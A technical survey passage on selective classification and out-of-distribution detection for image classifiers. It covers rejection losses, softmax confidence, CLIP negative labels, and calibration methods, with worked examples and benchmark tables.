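*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, traces architectures built for this purpose back to SelectiveNet, which Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv introduced in 2019. SelectiveNet has a second output layer, the selection head, which gives each image a number g between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). The developer chooses a target coverage c, such as 80%, before training. The main part of the loss is:

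L = Σₙ gₙℓₙ / Σₙ gₙ + λ · max(0, c − ḡ)²

Here ℓₙ is the cross-entropy loss on image n, and ḡ is the average of g over the training images. The first term is the average loss on the images the network accepts. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. The average is 0.6 if the network accepts all four, and 0.13 if it rejects the last one. Lowering g for an image reduces this term exactly when the image's loss is above the current average. The second term adds a penalty whenever ḡ is below c, which stops the network from accepting only a few easy images. A third output layer, used only during training, classifies every image so that the rejected ones also help train the shared features.

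Deep Gamblers, which Ziyin Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses an extra output K+1 instead of a selection head. It treats classification as a bet. The network divides a stake of 1 among the K classes and a reserve. Money on the correct class pays o times the bet, money on any other class is lost, and the network keeps the reserve. The loss is:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ log [ p(yₙ | xₙ) + p(K+1 | xₙ) / o ]

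Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the winnings. Suppose o is 2 and, of all the training images that look like a certain image, 60% have the label cat, 20% dog and 20% horse. The average loss is smallest when the network bets 20% on cat and keeps 80% in reserve. If 90% of the images have the label cat and 5% each of the others, the best split is 80% on cat and 20% in reserve. At this payoff, the best reserve is twice the share of labels that differ from the most common one, up to a maximum of 100%. (If only two labels are possible, dividing the stake between them works equally well.)

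The reserve also limits the loss from wrong labels. Suppose someone has labelled a clear picture of a cat as a dog. A network that gives dog a probability of 0.5% has a cross-entropy loss of 5.3 on this image, so training pushes it strongly to memorise the mistake. A network that puts its whole stake in reserve has a loss of only 0.69.

Self-adaptive training, from Lang Huang and colleagues in 2020, gradually moves such images into the extra class:

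L = −(1/N) Σₙ [ tₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ) + (1 − tₙ) log p(K+1 | xₙ) ]

The target tₙ starts at 1 and then follows a running average of the probability the network gives to the image's label. If that probability stays near 20%, the target falls towards 0.2, and most of the image's weight in the loss moves to class K+1.

In all three methods, the network learns to abstain on ID images that are ambiguous, difficult or mislabelled. A classifier of cats, dogs and horses may or may not abstain when shown an aeroplane, because none of the losses includes a term for such images.

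### Ignoring the rejection output

Leo Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), tested whether the rejection outputs caused these methods' results. They kept the trained networks but ignored the selection head or extra class, and thresholded the highest softmax probability instead. This worked significantly better on every dataset and at every coverage level they tried, without extra computation. They concluded that the earlier gains came from training a classifier that generalised better, not from the rejection outputs.

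The betting formula suggests why a rejection output adds little to an ordinary classifier. At a payoff of 2, the best reserve depends only on the share of the most common label, which is also the highest probability an ideal ordinary classifier would output. The two scores therefore rank images in the same order, except that the reserve is the same for all images where that share is below 50%. A real network must also learn the rejection output from the training images that are still difficult for it, and these probably become scarce as it fits the training set.

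Feng and colleagues also added a penalty on the entropy of the class probabilities, which pushes the network to concentrate probability on one class. This improved the results further. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes their recipe as a separate method, which trains with SelectiveNet's loss and the entropy penalty, then selects by softmax confidence.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out that softmax confidence also has a weakness, which is its sensitivity to the scale of the logits. If one image has logits of 2, 1, −9 and −9, and another has 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, their highest probabilities are 73% and 60%. Multiplying all the logits by four raises these to 98.2% and 99.3%, which reverses their order without changing either prediction. The paper proposes scores based on margins between the raw logits. One such score, the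 highest logit minus the second-highest, gives the same order at any scale.

### Softmax confidence under several kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues made a similar comparison for Deep Gamblers in their FD-Shifts benchmark, but did not test SelectiveNet or self-adaptive training. They used six in-distribution datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife-camera photographs, tissue slides and broad ImageNet categories. The benchmark includes ordinary test images, corrupted images, new sub-classes of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape for a classifier trained on apes) and entirely new classes.

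The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 as AURC, the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds. For the last three rows, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the classifier gets wrong and counted every accepted OOD image as an error.

| CIFAR-100 test | Ordinary network, softmax | Deep Gamblers network, softmax | Deep Gamblers network, abstention output |
|---|---|---|---|
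| Familiar images | 6.7% | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| Corrupted images | 26.9% | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| New sub-classes | 21.7% | 21.6% | 37.6% |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 31.1% | 31.1% | 32.5% |
| New classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 31.8% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| New classes (house numbers) | 54.6% | 54.7% | 52.0% |

The softmax columns average 50 passes through the network with random units switched off, which gives them a small advantage. In the ordinary network, this averaging lowered AURC on familiar images from 7.0% to 6.7%, so it probably can't explain the difference between 6.6% and 9.0%.

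The other datasets mostly agree. On familiar test images, the abstention output did worse than softmax on five of the six datasets, the exception being tissue slides. It also did worse in all four tests with closely related new classes. In all seven tests with more distant new classes, however, it did better. (FD-Shifts counts Tiny ImageNet as distant from CIFAR, whereas OpenOOD counts it as near.)

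The advantage on distant images is surprising because the abstention output was trained without outliers. A plausible reason is that the abstention output depends on the overall level of the known-class logits, while softmax over the known classes alone does not. The highest raw logit also depends on this level, and it beat softmax in six of the same seven tests on ordinary networks.

Deep Gamblers training itself seems to have helped somewhat. For the smaller, convolutional networks, softmax confidence on a network trained this way was the best score on the familiar images of three datasets. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' conclusion, though on CIFAR-100 it beat ordinary training by only 0.1 points.

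No method in FD-Shifts beat softmax confidence across all tests. Two other scores learned from ID images did no better than Deep Gamblers overall. Detectors designed for OOD images did better mainly on distant new classes. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, for example, the Mahalanobis detector lowered AURC on Tiny ImageNet from 25.5% to 22.2%, but raised it on new sub-classes from 7.0% to 15.8%. A classifier can often label images from a new sub-class correctly, so a detector that ranks those images low rejects many correct predictions.

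Earlier comparisons may have underestimated softmax because of rounding. When a vision transformer is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its highest probability to exactly 1, so these images can no longer be ranked by confidence. This happened to 82% of images on CIFAR-10. Using 64-bit arithmetic cut AURC from 0.35% to 0.10% without changing any predictions. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit values in their comparison.

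*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) also objects to AURC, arguing that selective risk suits a single threshold but should not be averaged over many. If a classifier accepts only the most confident of its five answers and that answer is wrong, selective risk is 100%, although only one image in five has led to an error. The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all images, including rejected ones, which gives 20%. AURC therefore puts more weight on errors among the most confident answers, and a method that makes a few such errors could rank differently under AUGRC.

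### The distance from a perfect selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an oracle that accepts all of a classifier's correct answers before any wrong one. If the classifier's raw accuracy is a, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is:

- 100% if c is at most a
- a / c if c is greater than a

With a raw accuracy of 80%, the oracle makes no errors up to 80% coverage and is right on 88.9% of its answers at 90% coverage. A real system with the same raw accuracy might be right on 94% of its answers at 70% coverage, 6 points below the oracle.

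They attribute the gap to five sources. Some images are so ambiguous that nobody could predict their labels with certainty. The network may be too simple to learn the best decision rule, or its confidence scores may not reliably rank right answers above wrong ones. A finite test set adds random error. The fifth source combines imperfect optimisation with changes in the data after training.

Their formal result is an upper bound on the gap, but the definition of the second source seems to be faulty. They define it for two classes as the average difference between the probability that the classifier is right and the probability of class 1. Suppose that 10% of images belong to class 1, that nothing in the images distinguishes the classes, and that the classifier always answers "class 1". It is right on 10% of images at any coverage. At 10% coverage the oracle is right on 100%, so the gap is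 90 points. Ambiguity contributes 10 points to the bound. Ranking contributes nothing, and neither does the second source, because the two probabilities in its definition are both 10%. The bound is therefore 10 points, below the actual gap. The five sources are still a useful list of what can go wrong, and the experiments don't depend on the bound.

In those experiments, larger networks came closer to the oracle on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. At a given coverage, networks were less accurate on the CIFAR images that human labellers disagreed about most. Rabanser and Papernot then compared ways of improving confidence on CIFAR-100, using the gap from the oracle averaged over all coverage levels. Self-adaptive training narrowed the gap slightly, and an ensemble of five networks narrowed it most. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap.

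The result for self-adaptive training qualifies Feng and colleagues' explanation. Comparing the network with the oracle, which has the same raw accuracy, removes much of the benefit of having a more accurate classifier. The remaining improvement suggests that the training also helps the network rank answers a little better, whichever output the system uses to reject.

The gap widened as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and it was also larger on tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data. They tested only images from known classes and left the rejection of OOD images to future work.

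### Adding classes by name

A vision-language model lets a developer add classes to a classifier without training on images of them. CLIP, the best-known such model, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. It turns images and text into lists of numbers, and measures how well an image matches a phrase by the cosine of the angle between their lists. To build a classifier, the developer supplies only the class names, and CLIP picks the name that best matches each image.

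Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of names of other things, called negative labels. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet and keeps the 10,000 whose text lies farthest from the known class names. The acceptance score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known names:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(cos(x, k) / τ) / [ Σ_known exp(cos(x, k) / τ) + Σ_negative exp(cos(x, j) / τ) ]

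The temperature τ is 0.01, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in weight. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "teapot", "cat" gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of "teapot". S(x) corresponds to 1 − p(K+1 | x) for a trained abstention class, except that 10,000 names replace the single extra output.

Many weak matches with negative labels can together cause a false alarm. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.20 to each of the 10,000 negative labels. Each negative label has 0.005% of the weight of "cat", but together they lower the score to 69%. NegLabel therefore splits the negative labels into 100 groups, computes a score with each group and averages the results, which raises this image's score to 99.5%.

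The table gives the share of OOD images that a medium-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) accepts when it accepts 95% of ImageNet-1K images. The comparison method, MCM, thresholds the highest softmax probability over the known class names only.

| OOD test set | Known names only (MCM) | With negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 32.2% | 1.9% |
| SUN scenes | 38.8% | 20.5% |
| Places scenes | 46.2% | 35.6% |
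| Textures | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Average | 43.9% | 25.4% |

Some of the remaining false positives may come from mistakes in the test sets, since Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein found known objects in more than half of the Places images they checked. The result on plants is the most impressive but also the easiest to explain, because ImageNet-1K has few plant classes while WordNet has names for many plants.

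Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many labels with a simple model in which each negative label matches an image independently. Suppose a label matches 1% of ID images and 2% of OOD images, and the system rejects images with too many matches. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then also accepts about 14% of OOD images with 1,000 labels, but only about 2% with 2,000. In practice, adding labels helps only up to a point, because the later ones are closer to the known classes. The average false positive rate fell from 36.1% with 1,000 labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000. Choosing labels by their distance from the known classes also helped, since 10,000 random words gave a rate of 34.7%.

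Negative labels affect only whether the system accepts an image. The classifier still chooses a class by comparing the image with the known names alone, so raw accuracy stays the same, as it does with any threshold applied after training.

Like the models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, CLIP has probably already learned many of the "unfamiliar" classes, in this case along with their names. This makes the task easier than for a network that has seen only the known classes.

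Results are much worse on test sets closer to ImageNet's own classes. *ClusterMine* (2025) ran NegLabel with a larger CLIP model and 40,000 negative labels. This setup accepted 6.8% of iNaturalist images but 47.1% of NINCO images and 48.3% of ImageNet-OOD images.

Three papers from 2026 try to choose better labels. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* criticises NegLabel for choosing labels by comparing texts with each other, although the detector later compares texts with images. *TINS* instead chooses labels that lie far from average ID images. This requires example images for each known class, so class names alone are no longer enough. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* corrects for mined labels that fit the known classes, and reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

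*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows how much NegLabel's performance depends on having the right negative labels. It tested NegLabel's score with several lists of these labels. The OOD images come from ImageNet-1K's validation set and have 522 different labels. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted, for the same CLIP model as before and on average over all the vision-language models tested.

| Negative labels | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Average over models |
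|---|---|---|
| 5,000 distant words from WordNet | 80.2% | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of the known classes, from a language model | 73.4% | 58.6% |
| The true names of the OOD images | 33.6% | 13.8% |

WordNet's distant words help little here, because NegLabel by design leaves out the names closest to the known classes. A language model can supply many of those names without the developer having to collect any photographs. In the last row, which uses the correct names, five of the models accepted fewer than 10% of the OOD images, which shows that most of the errors come from missing names. That row is not a usable detector, because it requires knowing what the unfamiliar images show.

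## Whether calibration improves rejection, and whether rejection improves calibration

Better calibration does not automatically make rejection more accurate, nor does rejecting doubtful images automatically improve calibration on the rest. Rejection by threshold depends on whether the images that should be accepted score higher than those that should be rejected, while calibration depends on whether the scores match how often the classifier is right.

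### Temperature scaling

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and the usual remedy is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer leaves the trained network as it is and chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on ID validation images. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. With T = 2, the cat, dog and horse logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, instead of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% with T = 1.

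Dividing all the logits of an image by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If cat was the most likely class before, it still is, so every prediction stays the same and raw accuracy doesn't change.

The effect on rejection is almost as limited. With two classes, the highest probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. Scaling shrinks all the gaps in proportion, so the images keep their order, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images accepts the same images as before. With three or more classes, the order can change, as in the earlier example where multiplying the logits by four reversed two images. But nothing in the procedure makes helpful changes more likely.

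Temperature scaling chooses T without using OOD images. Suppose a network has 95% confidence on a group of ID images but gets only 80% of them right, and temperature scaling lowers its confidence to 80%. An OOD image with the same logits also gets 80% confidence, although every known class is wrong for it. If half of the images at that confidence in deployment are OOD, only 40% of the predicted labels are right.

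Thulasidasan and colleagues included temperature scaling in their comparison of OOD detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, temperature scaling changed FPR95, here the share of ID images rejected, from 26.5% to 26.4% on Places365 and from 24.6% to 25.1% on house numbers. The standard deviations over training runs were between 2 and 6 points, so both changes are well within the variation between runs. The largest change, from 52.8% to 55.9%, was on Gaussian noise, where the standard deviations were around 20 points.

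They suggest that temperature scaling loses discriminative power because it lowers confidence on ID images too. Their AUROC values barely support this. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose by 0.5 to 1.0 points on all five OOD test sets, and on CIFAR-100 it fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points on all five. Lower confidence doesn't harm a detector if the images stay in the same order when ranked by confidence, and here that order hardly changed.

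### A calibrated classifier that cannot rank

Temperature scaling changes little because it adjusts only one number. Methods that calibrate a network during training can change much more, including how the network ranks images by confidence. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the new ranking separates correct predictions from wrong ones well.

A classifier that labels 80 of 100 ID images correctly, with 80% confidence on every image, is perfectly calibrated on them and has an ECE of zero. But no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. At a threshold of 79% it accepts all 100 images, and at 81% it rejects them all. Its AUROC for this separation is 50%, the same as guessing.

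The second classifier has 99% confidence on its 80 right answers and 90% on its 20 wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188, which is very poor. Yet rejecting predictions below 95% confidence removes all its errors and keeps all its correct answers, so its AUROC is 100%.

The second classifier would still mislead someone who took its confidence scores literally. A user who wanted at most a 10% chance of error might accept every answer with at least 90% confidence, and 20% of those answers would be wrong. Calibration helps in choosing a threshold when the user knows how bad an error is compared with a refusal. But the ranking of answers by confidence determines how many correct answers the system must reject to avoid its errors.

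### Calibration methods that make ranking worse

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether popular calibration methods help a threshold find a classifier's mistakes on ID images. They used several networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Besides mixup, which trains on blends of images, the methods included:

- label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over the other classes
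- focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently
- CS-KD, which penalises differences between the outputs for images of the same class
- an L1 penalty on large logits

The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 for separating right answers from wrong ones by softmax confidence.

| Training method | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
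| Ordinary | 90.8% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| CS-KD | 85.9% | 88.1% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| L1 penalty | 87.2% | 91.1% | 91.4% | 88.4% |

Ordinary training has the highest AUROC with every network. Label smoothing lowers AUROC the most, by 6 to 9 points. Focal loss lowers it only slightly, and most of its differences are about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-110, all five methods again score below ordinary training, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. These drops are smaller than on CIFAR-10 for every method except focal loss.

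The damage isn't due to lower accuracy. Training the ResNet-110 with mixup instead of the ordinary method raised its AURC, the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds, from 1.0% to 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues also report how far each AURC lies above the best possible value for that classifier's error rate. Together, the two figures imply an error rate of about 6.3% for the ordinary network and 5.9% for the mixup network. The mixup network made slightly fewer mistakes but was worse at ranking them below its correct answers.

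Mixup did better than ordinary training with all four networks, however, when measured by the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where the positives are presumably the correct answers. On the ResNet-110, for example, the rate was 41.2% with mixup and 45.0% with ordinary training. A developer who always runs the system at that threshold might therefore prefer mixup. Mixup's losses in AUROC and AURC must come from other thresholds, probably stricter ones, where high-confidence errors count for more.

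Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to how these methods reduce overconfidence. The methods bring average confidence down to average accuracy partly by lowering confidence on correct answers, which brings it closer to the confidence on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling does not improve error detection either. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, too, temperature scaling barely narrowed the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect one.

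They propose looking for flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely increase the loss. A correct answer with a wide margin over the other classes can survive a weight change that would overturn one with a narrow margin, so flatness and confident correct answers should go together. They combined two techniques for finding flat minima and report that this lowered confidence on wrong answers, kept it high on correct ones, and improved both error detection and calibration. Calibration and ranking are therefore compatible, even though several common methods improve one and worsen the other.

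### OOD detectors and ordinary mistakes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, extended the study to methods designed for OOD detection and found the same problem. They tested methods including outlier exposure (OE), ODIN, the energy score and the highest raw logit, and many made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones on ID images. They attribute this to the methods leaving the network underconfident on ID images it classifies correctly. They consider it a serious drawback because most images a deployed system receives come from known classes, so ordinary mistakes are common.

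The formula for OE's ideal output suggests one way this can happen. Suppose there are ten classes, and of the training images that resemble a certain image, 40% are outliers and 95% of the rest are cats. OE's confidence in "cat" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4/10 = 0.61. Another image resembles no outliers, but only 70% of the ID images like it are cats, so OE's confidence is 0.70. OE would therefore reject the first image sooner, even though, if both are ID, "cat" is right with 95% probability for the first and 70% for the second.

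That order makes sense if unfamiliar images are as common in use as they were in training and look the same, but it is a mistake if there are hardly any. The same is true of the order given by the highest known-class probability of a network with an abstention class, which is 0.57 for the first image and 0.70 for the second.

Zhu and colleagues also found, across several networks and datasets, a kind of overfitting in which a network gets worse during training at ranking its correct answers above its mistakes. A developer who decides when to stop training by accuracy alone could easily miss it.

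### Rejecting images whose confidence is unreliable

A selective classifier usually rejects images on which it has low confidence. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) proposes rejecting images on which the confidence is likely to be wrong. Its example is a network that estimates from a lung scan whether a patient will develop cancer within six years. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, "no cancer" is the most likely outcome, but a doctor would want to know the risk. If the network correctly estimates it at 30%, there is no reason to reject the scan.

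They call the goal selective calibration. Among accepted images to which the classifier gives confidence α, a share α should be right:

P(right | confidence = α, accepted) = α

Suppose 80% of scans come from a hospital where the predicted risks are exact, and 20% from one where the true risk is always 10 points higher than predicted. The average calibration error is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Rejecting every scan from the second hospital lowers this error to zero. A confidence threshold could not do this if both hospitals had the same mix of low-risk and high-risk patients.

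Fisch and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a small second network, the selector, to decide which images to accept. Its inputs include the classifier's confidence, its predicted class and several measures of how unusual the image is, such as the distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set. The main part of the loss compares pairs of images:

Σᵢⱼ gᵢ gⱼ · k(cᵢ, cⱼ) · (yᵢ − cᵢ)² · (yⱼ − cⱼ)²

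Here gᵢ is the selector's output for image i (between 0 and 1), cᵢ is the classifier's confidence, and yᵢ is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function k is largest when two images have the same confidence and falls as their confidences move apart. The loss is therefore high when the selector accepts many images with similar confidence and that confidence differs from the classifier's accuracy on them. A second term stops the selector from rejecting everything.

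This loss is an upper bound on the quantity they want to minimise. A classifier might have 50% confidence on one group of images and get 50% of them right, and have 90% confidence on another group and get 70% right. The first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 20 points. But the average of (y − c)² is 0.25 in both groups, so the loss penalises them equally. The selector may therefore reject some well-calibrated images with middling confidence.

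The selector is also trained on altered images, because a classifier's calibration often gets worse when images look different from the training data. Each batch of training images gets a different random combination of changes, such as rotation or higher contrast, and the selector is updated on the batches with the worst calibration. Unlabelled images are then used to set a threshold on the selector's score, g, that gives the desired coverage.

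They tested the method on versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with kinds of corruption absent from the selector's training data, and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital that had contributed none of that data. They report that calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, was 18% to 25% lower than with typical alternatives, such as accepting the images with the most confident predictions. The image classifiers had already undergone temperature scaling on clean images, so these gains were in addition to any from temperature scaling.

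Rejection by other rules did not reliably improve calibration. Rejecting images by two of the outlier scores sometimes left calibration worse on the accepted images than on all images, as did rejecting by ordinary confidence on some ImageNet corruptions. Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the altered training images, but a selector trained without them still improved calibration moderately.

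On the lung scans, the confidence threshold mostly kept patients with a very low predicted risk of developing cancer. It rejected a disproportionate number of those who did develop it, for whom the estimate mattered most. The selector rejected relatively fewer of these patients, and the scans it accepted had a distribution of confidence similar to that of the full set.

A selector of this kind can accept many images that the classifier is likely to get wrong, provided the classifier's confidence in them is correspondingly low, so it may let through more errors than a confidence threshold would. Fisch and colleagues also suggest that the system could still label a rejected image and withhold only the confidence. Raw accuracy doesn't change, because the classifier is fixed.

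None of these tests contains images from unknown classes. In principle, the same goal applies to them, since the selector should reject such an image because any confidence in a known class is too high. But this training uses only altered versions of familiar images, so it may not teach the selector to recognise a new class.

### Calibrating "none of these" along with the known classes

Systems often combine an OOD detector with a calibrated classifier. The detector scores how unusual an image is, and the system rejects the image if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it reports the classifier's probabilities. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, call this rule "reject or classify" and object that it always treats the choice to reject or accept an image as certain. It gives an image just below the threshold a 0% probability of being outside the known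 classes, and an image just above it a 100% probability.

Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration (U2C), turns u into one more logit. It needs no outlier images:

1. Compute u for ID validation images and find the threshold that the highest 5% exceed.
2. Relabel those 5% as class K+1.
3. Fit a nonlinear function τ that turns u into a logit for class K+1, by minimising cross-entropy on the relabelled images.
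4. For a new image, apply softmax to the K known logits, after temperature scaling, together with τ(u).

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0, and τ(u) is 1.5. The probabilities are 47% for cat, 17% for dog, 6% for horse and 29% for "none of these", so the system answers "cat". If τ(u) rises to 2.5, cat falls to 32% and "none of these" rises to 52%, so the system rejects the image.

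The decision now depends on how the extra logit compares with the highest known logit. An image with a moderate u can be rejected if no known class fits it well, and one with a high u can be accepted if some class fits it strongly. U2C therefore rejects more OOD images than reject-or-classify when the first case is more common among them than the second. U2C could do worse if the network is very confident about OOD images.

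Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared the two rules on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using four measures of unusualness. The table shows results for two of these measures, the highest known logit (with its sign reversed) and the distance to the nearest neighbours. In each cell, the first figure is for reject-or-classify and the second is for U2C.

| Test set | Highest logit, error | Highest logit, ECE | Neighbours, error | Neighbours, ECE |
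|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, familiar | 25.2% → 25.4% | 6.2% → 5.6% | 27.4% → 27.1% | 7.3% → 6.5% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted | 67.7% → 68.2% | 48.0% → 47.6% | 72.7% → 73.7% | 55.0% → 56.6% |
| ImageNet-R, other styles | 79.8% → 80.2% | 56.3% → 55.3% | 81.4% → 82.1% | 54.5% → 57.4% |
| NINCO | 77.2% → 75.0% | 40.3% → 37.0% | 73.3% → 68.2% | 35.1% → 31.0% |
| SSB-hard | 84.8% → 83.1% | 51.8% → 49.4% | 87.1% → 85.1% | 49.9% → 48.2% |
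| iNaturalist | 51.8% → 48.3% | 22.6% → 17.3% | 58.5% → 51.1% | 19.6% → 14.6% |
| Textures | 52.9% → 50.0% | 29.8% → 25.7% | 10.5% → 9.3% | 6.0% → 4.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 58.6% → 55.3% | 28.6% → 23.6% | 55.3% → 49.4% | 21.9% → 17.5% |

In the first three rows, the images belong to known classes, and every rejection counts as an error. In the other rows, the correct answer is always "none of these", so error is the share of OOD images the system accepts. Raw accuracy is the same under both rules, because neither changes which known class has the highest logit.

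The improvements are consistent but mostly small. U2C did not raise ECE on any OOD set with any of the four measures. Across all the test sets, it raised ECE only in the two cases in the table, both using the neighbour distance on corrupted or restyled images. U2C using the highest logit still accepted three quarters of NINCO's images, and its ECE on NINCO was 37%.

The Mahalanobis distance, one of the other measures, accepted only 30.8% of NINCO images under reject-or-classify, but part of its large apparent advantage comes from rejecting more images of every kind. Its error was 34.1% on familiar test images, compared with 24.9% on the validation images used to set the threshold, so it must have rejected far more than 5% of the familiar test images.

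The choice of τ has a larger effect than the choice between the two rules. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also tried a linear function to show why a nonlinear one is needed. With the ASH detector, the linear function raised the share of iNaturalist images accepted from 15.9% to 50.3%. With the highest logit, it lowered ECE from 6.2% to 1.7% on familiar images and from 48.0% to 21.8% on corrupted ones, both far lower than with the nonlinear function. But it raised ECE on iNaturalist from 22.6% to 32.2%. The nonlinear function is safer on distant OOD images, but it isn't better calibrated overall.

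The validation images relabelled as K+1 are the most unusual 5%, but they all belong to known classes. For the extra class, U2C therefore learns the probability that an image is as unusual as these, rather than the probability that it belongs to no known class. The two probabilities may be close for some collection of deployment images, but the fit does not ensure this.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report ECE separately for each test set, but a deployed system receives familiar and unfamiliar images together. Within each bin, overconfidence on one kind can cancel underconfidence on the other, so the ECE on a mixture is at most the average of the separate ECEs, weighted by each set's share of the images. With the highest logit and U2C, the ECE would be at most 21.3% on a test set that was half ImageNet and half NINCO, and at most 7.2% if NINCO made up only 5% of the images. The same system can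 look poorly or fairly well calibrated depending on the proportion of OOD images in the test set.

### Why an abstention probability fits only one outlier share

A classifier trained on outliers learns its abstention probability from images outside the known classes. This probability has a clearer meaning than in U2C, but it is correct only when outliers are as common as they were in training.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 500 ID images and 500 outliers. Images of a certain appearance make up 2% of the ID images and 8% of the outliers, which is 10 and 40 images. The correct abstention probability for that appearance is 40/50, or 80%. In use, 1,000 images arrive and only 5% of them are unfamiliar. The same appearance accounts for 2% of the 950 ID images and 8% of the 50 unfamiliar ones, which is 19 and 4 images. The correct abstention probability is now 4/23, or about 17%.

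The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let r be the network's abstention probability, π the share of outliers in training and π′ the share in use. The corrected probability r′ satisfies:

r′ / (1 − r′) = r / (1 − r) · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the example, the training odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying them by (0.05/0.95)/(0.5/0.5) gives odds of 0.21, which is a probability of 17.4%.

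The known classes share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. If the network's original outputs were 15% for cat, 5% for dog and 80% for "none of these", the corrected values are 62%, 21% and 17%. The most likely answer changes from "none of these" to "cat". A developer can make this correction without retraining by adding the logarithm of the factor, here −2.94, to the abstention logit.

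The correction doesn't change the ranking by r, and in the ideal case neither does changing the number of training outliers. The correction matters to a developer who uses r as a probability, for instance by rejecting an image when "none of these" is the most likely answer.

Adjusting the probabilities for a different share of outliers can also change how images rank by their highest known-class probability. Suppose one image has 50% for cat and 50% for "none of these", and another has 58% for cat, 38% for dog and 4% for "none of these". The second ranks higher at first, but if the outlier share falls from 50% to 5%, the first image's cat probability rises to 95% and the second's to only 60%.

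### What must be known to apply the correction

The training share π is usually easy to find, but it must be the share that the loss used. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained with 100,000 outliers and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so π would be about two thirds if every image counted equally. An predicted outlier probability of 80% would then correspond to 9.5% if outliers made up 5% of deployment inputs. Weighting the loss or drawing a fixed number of outliers for each training batch changes π.

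The deployment share is harder to determine, and Zhu and colleagues treat it as unknown in their definition of OOD detection. A developer could estimate it by having people check a random sample of the images the system receives. If they found 50 unfamiliar images among 1,000, the estimate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The corrected probability in the example would then lie between about 13% and 22%. The share may change later, for example when a new kind of product or disease appears, and the developer would have to measure it again.

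The formula also assumes that the outliers and ID images in use look like those in training, which is the hardest condition to meet. If the appearance in the example makes up 30% of unfamiliar images in use instead of 8%, then at an unfamiliar share of 5%, 1,000 images would include 15 unfamiliar and 19 familiar ones with that appearance. The correct probability that such an image is unfamiliar is therefore 44%, but the formula gives 17%, and knowing the exact deployment share would not reveal the mistake.

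Finally, the correction for the deployment share treats r as the true probability, so the network's output must already be calibrated at the training share. A real network may be overconfident about "none of these", just as it may be about cats. A developer could first apply temperature scaling on a validation set that contains both kinds of image in the training proportions, and then correct for the deployment share.

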